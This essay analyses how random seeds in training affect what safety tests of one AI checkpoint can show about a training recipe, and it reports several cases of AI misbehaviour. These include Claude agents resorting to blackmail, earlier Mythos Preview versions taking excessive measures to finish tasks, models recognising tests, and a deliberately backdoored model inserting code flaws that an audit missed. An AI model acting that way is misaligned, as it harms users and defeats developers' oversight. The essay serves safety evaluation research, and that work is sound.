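A test of a trained model can support a claim about that checkpoint, about the training recipe that produced it, or about the cause of its behaviour. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), an assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, makes claims of all three kinds. Anthropic does not believe this model has dangerous coherent goals, which it would pursue consistently across situations. It believes its development process "tends to produce" models without such goals. It also attributes blackmail by Claude models working as agents to behaviour from pretraining that later training did not sufficiently suppress.

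Each kind of claim needs different evidence:

| Claim | Example from the yellow-line mazes | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| This checkpoint pursues the intended goal | Agent-3016 goes for lines | Tests of that checkpoint in many distinguishing situations |
| This recipe produces such checkpoints | Agents trained on a yellow line go for lines | The same tests on checkpoints from several independent runs |
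| A given cause explains the behaviour | Relying on the green channel makes an agent prefer green lines | Experiments that change the suspected cause and hold everything else fixed |

A causal claim can concern one checkpoint or a whole training recipe. Blanking out the green channel could show whether Agent-3016 relies on green. To show that something in the training makes agents rely on green, the researcher has to change that part and retrain, using several seeds for each version. With only one run per version, the seed could explain the difference, as it did for the differences behind several of Kirouane and Petrocheilos's conclusions about their training data.

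Ramanauskas and Şimşek warn that an explanation of a model's behaviour "might be true for that particular checkpoint" but fail after retraining with another seed. For example, Agent-3472 preferred a yellow gem to a green line, and Agent-3016 had the opposite preference. A researcher who had trained only the first might have concluded that training on a yellow line makes agents follow colour, or, having trained only the second, that it makes them follow shape.

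### How much a passed test adds

Suppose that 10% of a recipe's runs produce a model that pursues a proxy goal and the other 90% produce a sound one. A developer trains one model, and it passes a test. If r is the share of proxy runs, a is the chance that a proxy run passes and b is the chance that a sound run passes, the chance that this model pursues the proxy is now

r × a / (r × a + (1 − r) × b)

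On an in-distribution test, a and b are equal, so they cancel and the chance stays at 10%, however long the test is.

Now suppose the test contains distinguishing situations, and that proxy runs pass it 20% of the time and sound runs 95% of the time. Each independent pass lowers the chance considerably:

| Passes | Chance that the model pursues the proxy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 2.3% |
| 2 | 0.5% |
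| 3 | 0.1% |

Independence is a strong condition here. If a proxy run passes because the cheese happens to lie on its way to the corner, it will pass three tests in similar mazes for the same reason, and the chance will stay close to 2.3%.

The tester also needs to know which proxy to look for. Suppose that half of the proxy runs pursue a goal nobody has thought of, which produces the right behaviour in all three tests. These runs pass as often as sound ones, so three passes lower the overall chance of a proxy only from 10% to 5.3%.

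A developer can estimate how often a bad model passes by deliberately making bad models and testing them. Anthropic reports that its fully automated audit identified the concerning behaviour in 7 of 10 cases where researchers had instructed a model to behave oddly. The audit therefore missed 30%, which is not far from the 20% in the example, but with only ten cases the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Models that acquire a proxy by accident may also be easier or harder to catch than models that act on instructions.

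Models can sometimes recognise a test, which may raise the pass rate of bad ones. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that all the models it tested could reliably tell its test scenarios from real use when asked to, but this doesn't show that they behave differently as a result. If recognising the test raised the pass rate of proxy runs from 20% to 80%, three passes would leave a 6.2% chance that a run is a proxy run. The effect can also go the other way. In a study described in OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, models that reasoned a lot about a test's purpose respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the test still tended to do better in real use.

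The result also depends on the starting figure of 10%. If half of a recipe's runs pursued the proxy, the same three passes would leave a chance of 0.9%, nine times as high. The starting figure describes the recipe, so a claim about one checkpoint depends partly on what is known about other runs.

### Why not test only the model in use?

It seems sensible to spend the whole testing budget on the one checkpoint that will be used, since a bad run does no harm if it is never deployed. In the example above, passing three tests lowered the risk from 10% to 0.1%, whereas learning from many extra runs that the true rate was 5% would only have halved it. Testing can also continue after release. Anthropic's main answer to the problem of models recognising tests is to monitor the model while it does real work inside the company, and what the company learns applies to that exact model. On this view,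 seed variation is a problem for researchers who compare training recipes.

Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, consider a version of this argument for image classifiers. They study formal verification, in which a program tries to prove that no small change to an image would change its label. Each proof applies to only one model, so a developer could train several and keep the one with the most proofs. Le and Cao object that this turns the seed into a setting to tune after seeing the results. They also doubt that a model has learned the structure of a problem if changing the seed is enough to make it much more robust.

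Their first objection is much weaker if the developer retests the chosen model on fresh data. The argument for testing the finished model seems largely right when the developer is deciding whether to release it, but seed variation is still relevant.

Tests miss some of a model's behaviour. OpenAI writes that nobody can put a model in every possible environment, so developers have to rely on proxies for its general behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed during internal use in ways its earlier evaluations had not captured. The company then paused access. The most concerning early behaviour of Anthropic's Mythos Preview also appeared in complex internal work rather than in the evaluation suite.

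Anthropic has also run four exercises in which auditors examined deliberately misaligned models. In the latest, researchers had trained a model to insert flaws into code, but only after it had worked through several sessions with the same external memory file. The audit missed this, although the company's monitoring did detect the harmful behaviour. Gaps like this in testing can do more damage when a training recipe produces bad models more often.

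Developers also retrain. If a company trains 20 successive models with recipes that each have a 10% chance of producing a proxy goal, it should expect about two models with proxy goals. Suppose each model faces three tests. If proxy runs pass each test 20% of the time, the chance that at least one such model passes all three is about 1.6%. If they pass each test 80% of the time, the chance is about 65%. Test results from one model don't carry over to the next, so the company has to repeat the tests each time. It can use the recipe's rate to estimate how often there will be a proxy goal to detect.

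A company deciding whether to begin a large training run has no checkpoint to test yet, so it can rely only on evidence about the training recipe and similar models.

All copies of a deployed model share the result of one seed. Suppose 10% of seeds produce a model that pursues the proxy. If a company runs 1,000 copies of one checkpoint, there is a 10% chance that all 1,000 pursue the proxy. If it runs 1,000 separately trained models, about 100 would. The expected number is the same, but with one checkpoint there may be no unaffected copy to notice the problem. Anthropic writes that agents that rarely misbehave can supervise one another if their failures are independent. Copies of one checkpoint with the same proxy would not meet that condition. An advantage of sharing weights is that anyone who discovers a fault in one copy knows that the others have it too.

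### Training the same model several times

The most direct remedy is to repeat the whole training process with different seeds and test every resulting system. It is the only remedy discussed here that measures the full variation between seeds for a training recipe, but the compute it requires grows in proportion to the number of runs. Ramanauskas and Şimşek consider repeated training infeasible for frontier models.

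Retraining from several seeds can exceed the compute budget for smaller models as well. *SHARD* (2026), a paper on training language models to be safe and helpful, reports that it could not do this for every model. Instead, it generated five answers to each of 50 prompts from two of its seven models, keeping each trained model fixed. The share of answers that a judge preferred to the baseline varied by a few percentage points. This measures the randomness in sampling answers from one checkpoint and, as *SHARD* acknowledges, does not replace retraining.

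A few runs can be enough when an effect is large. *DACE* (2026) compares two ways of training a model to resist harmful requests, with three seeds for each. The differences in the main safety scores were 10 to 100 times larger than the spread between seeds, so they are very unlikely to be due to chance. The differences in following instructions and answering harmless requests were small enough that *DACE* treats them as noise. *DACE* repeats the training for only one model, with 7 billion parameters, and nearly all its other results come from single runs. Three seeds can also easily miss an occasional failure.

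Another possibility is to change the training so that the seed matters less. Minimax regret training does this in grid worlds, but only where the reward function ranks the options.

### Repeating only the last stage

Repeating only a language model's post-training (the stages after pretraining, including safety training) takes much less compute than repeating all of its training. It reveals some variation, since Fraser and colleagues found that models with the same pretraining differed in harmfulness.

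How much it misses depends on the behaviour. Chang and colleagues took 75 small pretrained models, covering 25 data recipes with three pretraining seeds each, and gave every one the same safety training with two seeds. They then measured how often each of the resulting 150 models failed to refuse each of about 3,200 harmful prompts, and correlated these rates between pairs of models:

| What the two models share | Average correlation |
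|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same pretraining data, but different runs | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Repeating the pretraining with different seeds would have shown that the seed has a large effect on which prompts a model refuses. Someone who repeated only the last stage of training would have concluded that it has hardly any effect.

The results differ for the overall refusal rate. The data recipe accounted for 49% of the variance in this rate, the pretraining run for 32% and the post-training seed for 19%. On these figures, repeating post-training alone would reveal a little over a third of the variance that comes from seeds. The estimates are imprecise, and the post-training share could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 37%. Repeating post-training is still worth doing because it takes little compute, but a small spread between the repeats does not show that the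 full recipe is stable.

### Using smaller or older models as stand-ins

Developers can also study smaller models and assume that larger ones behave similarly. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run in August while it used "smaller-scale training and evaluations" to gather evidence of alignment. The large checkpoint did not yet exist, so the company could only test other systems.

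Experiments on small models may give a rough estimate of how much runs of larger models differ. In the study by Chang and colleagues, sharing a pretraining run raised the correlation by 0.204 in models with 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at 1 billion. The effect was similar across this nearly sevenfold range of model sizes. But the largest frontier models are hundreds of times bigger than the largest model in the study, and the effect may be different at that scale.

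Small models used as stand-ins for large ones are worse for predicting what a specific large model will do. If two models of the same size, trained on the same data, refuse noticeably different prompts, a smaller model's refusals are a poor guide to which prompts a larger one will refuse. Larger models may also have goals or abilities that no small model has.

Anthropic similarly uses evidence from an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, to assess Mythos Preview. It found that small changes to its normal training process did not readily make variants of Sonnet 4 coherently or subtly misaligned. This is useful evidence about the training recipe, because it suggests that good behaviour doesn't depend on getting every detail right. However, Mythos Preview is much more capable than Sonnet 4, and Anthropic says this significantly limits its confidence that the finding carries over.

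### Looking for disagreement between runs

Comparing two or more runs of a recipe can help researchers find a proxy that nobody has thought of. A researcher gives all the models the same wide range of unfamiliar situations and looks for those in which they act differently. Each disagreement points to a possible distinguishing situation, which the researcher can study to work out which features the models are responding to. The yellow-line study used a similar process, in which differences in how agents behaved on the green line led to the explanation in terms of colour channels.

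Detecting that two runs differ may not take many situations. Chang and colleagues could identify which of the 75 pretraining runs a model came from in 98% of cases, using its responses to a random 50 of their prompts. Determining whether a difference matters is harder, because many differences will be harmless.

The method needs at least one run that behaves differently from the others. If 10% of runs pursue the proxy, two runs will include both kinds only 18% of the time, and five runs 41% of the time. If every run pursues the same proxy, the method will find no difference between them, as with the BERT models that all failed on passive sentences.

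### Choosing the best seed

If some runs turn out better than others, a developer could train several and keep the best. This works only if the chosen run is really better and didn't just do well on one test.

Le and Cao tested this with ten small image classifiers trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and ten trained on pictures of the surface of Mars, some of which show frost. They stopped training each model once it reached 99.4% accuracy on digits or 84% on frost. A verification program then had five minutes for each of 100 images to prove that no change of up to ε in each pixel would alter the model's label. A model's certified robustness is the share of images for which the program found a proof.

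The digit classifiers' accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.057 percentage points. Their certified robustness at ε = 0.007 had a mean of 54.3% and a standard deviation of 28.9 points, so accuracy could not be used to tell which of these models were robust.

Le and Cao then split the 100 images in half and checked whether the models with the most proofs on one half also had the most on the other. The correlations between halves were 0.966 to 0.989 for digits, depending on ε, and 0.311 to 0.834 for the Mars pictures. Selecting a lucky seed would have worked well for digits but unreliably for the Mars pictures. Le and Cao conclude that a developer cannot count on a lucky seed staying robust.

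Test noise probably explains much of this contrast. At the value of ε with the lowest correlation, the Mars classifiers had a mean robustness of 62.1% and a standard deviation of 5.9 points. Testing on 100 images would alone produce a standard deviation of up to about 4.9 points between identical models. These seeds therefore had little real difference to select for, and halving the test made that difference harder to detect. At the largest ε, the standard deviation was 11.8 points, and the correlation rose to 0.733. Each correlation also uses only ten models, so a measured value of 0.311 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from moderately negative to strongly positive.

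Selecting among seeds can work if the differences between them are large compared with the noise in the test, as a clear difference in goals, such as 80% against 20% of mazes, would be. The developer should also use one set of tests to choose the model and another to judge it. Anthropic describes a similar separation for its fixes to alignment problems. It builds a small fixed test that recreates a problem, develops the fix against that test, and keeps its audits and deployment monitoring out of the process so that they remain a fair check.

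Selection is riskier when most runs are bad. If 90% of runs pursue the proxy, and the developer keeps training until one passes the three tests described earlier, the chosen model has a 7.7% chance of being a proxy run that passed by chance. If only 10% of runs pursue the proxy, that chance falls to 0.1%. Readers can't tell these cases apart from the chosen model's test results alone, so the developer should also publish the number of runs and how many failed.

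A lucky run may also be impossible to recreate from its seed, so a developer who wants to keep the result has to save the weights. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed on their own hardware. The new models were barely more similar to the original, or to each other, than models trained from different seeds.

### What developers report about repeated runs

Published accounts of how developers assess frontier models focus on the model or training run at hand. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Its long-term aim is a safety case, a structured argument from evidence about risk, which aviation and nuclear power already use. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make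 training AI models safer in three key ways* lists the main recommendations, such as cleaning up training data, securing training environments, and monitoring that can pause a run automatically. It also lists using checkpoints from frontier runs to attack the company's own defences, but does not list training a model again to see whether it turns out the same.

OpenAI describes three approaches to measuring alignment: fixed evaluations for known problems, observation of models in training and real use, and AI agents that search for bad behaviour. During reinforcement learning, the company tracks signs of misalignment from step to step and uses them to decide whether to continue, change or pause the run. This can reveal changes within a run, but none of the three approaches compares runs with different seeds. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says a model needs a safety review before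 it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. These measures suit claims about a single checkpoint, and OpenAI mostly uses them to decide what to do with that checkpoint.

Anthropic's claim about what its process tends to produce is broader, because it concerns a training recipe. The main evidence is that none of its earlier frontier models showed signs of coherent misaligned goals after release, and Anthropic argues that those models could not have hidden such goals reliably. Each model had its own training run, so the record offers some information about variation between runs. But the models also differed in size, data and methods, so they are a loose substitute for repeated runs of one recipe. Anthropic gives the argument less weight than before, because Mythos Preview is a bigger step up in capability than earlier releases were.

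The same document shows how much can change between versions of one model. All the severe incidents in which Mythos Preview took excessive measures to finish a task involved earlier versions, from before some of the most effective changes to its training. Staff had used those versions extensively, and some outside customers had access to them. Anthropic had added training environments that penalised such behaviour, and it attributes the original problem partly to gaps in what the earlier training covered. The improvement between versions only partly supports this causal claim, because other things may also have changed. Repeating the last stage of training a few times with the new environments and a few times without them would be a stronger test, and would take a small fraction of the compute needed to retrain the model from the start.
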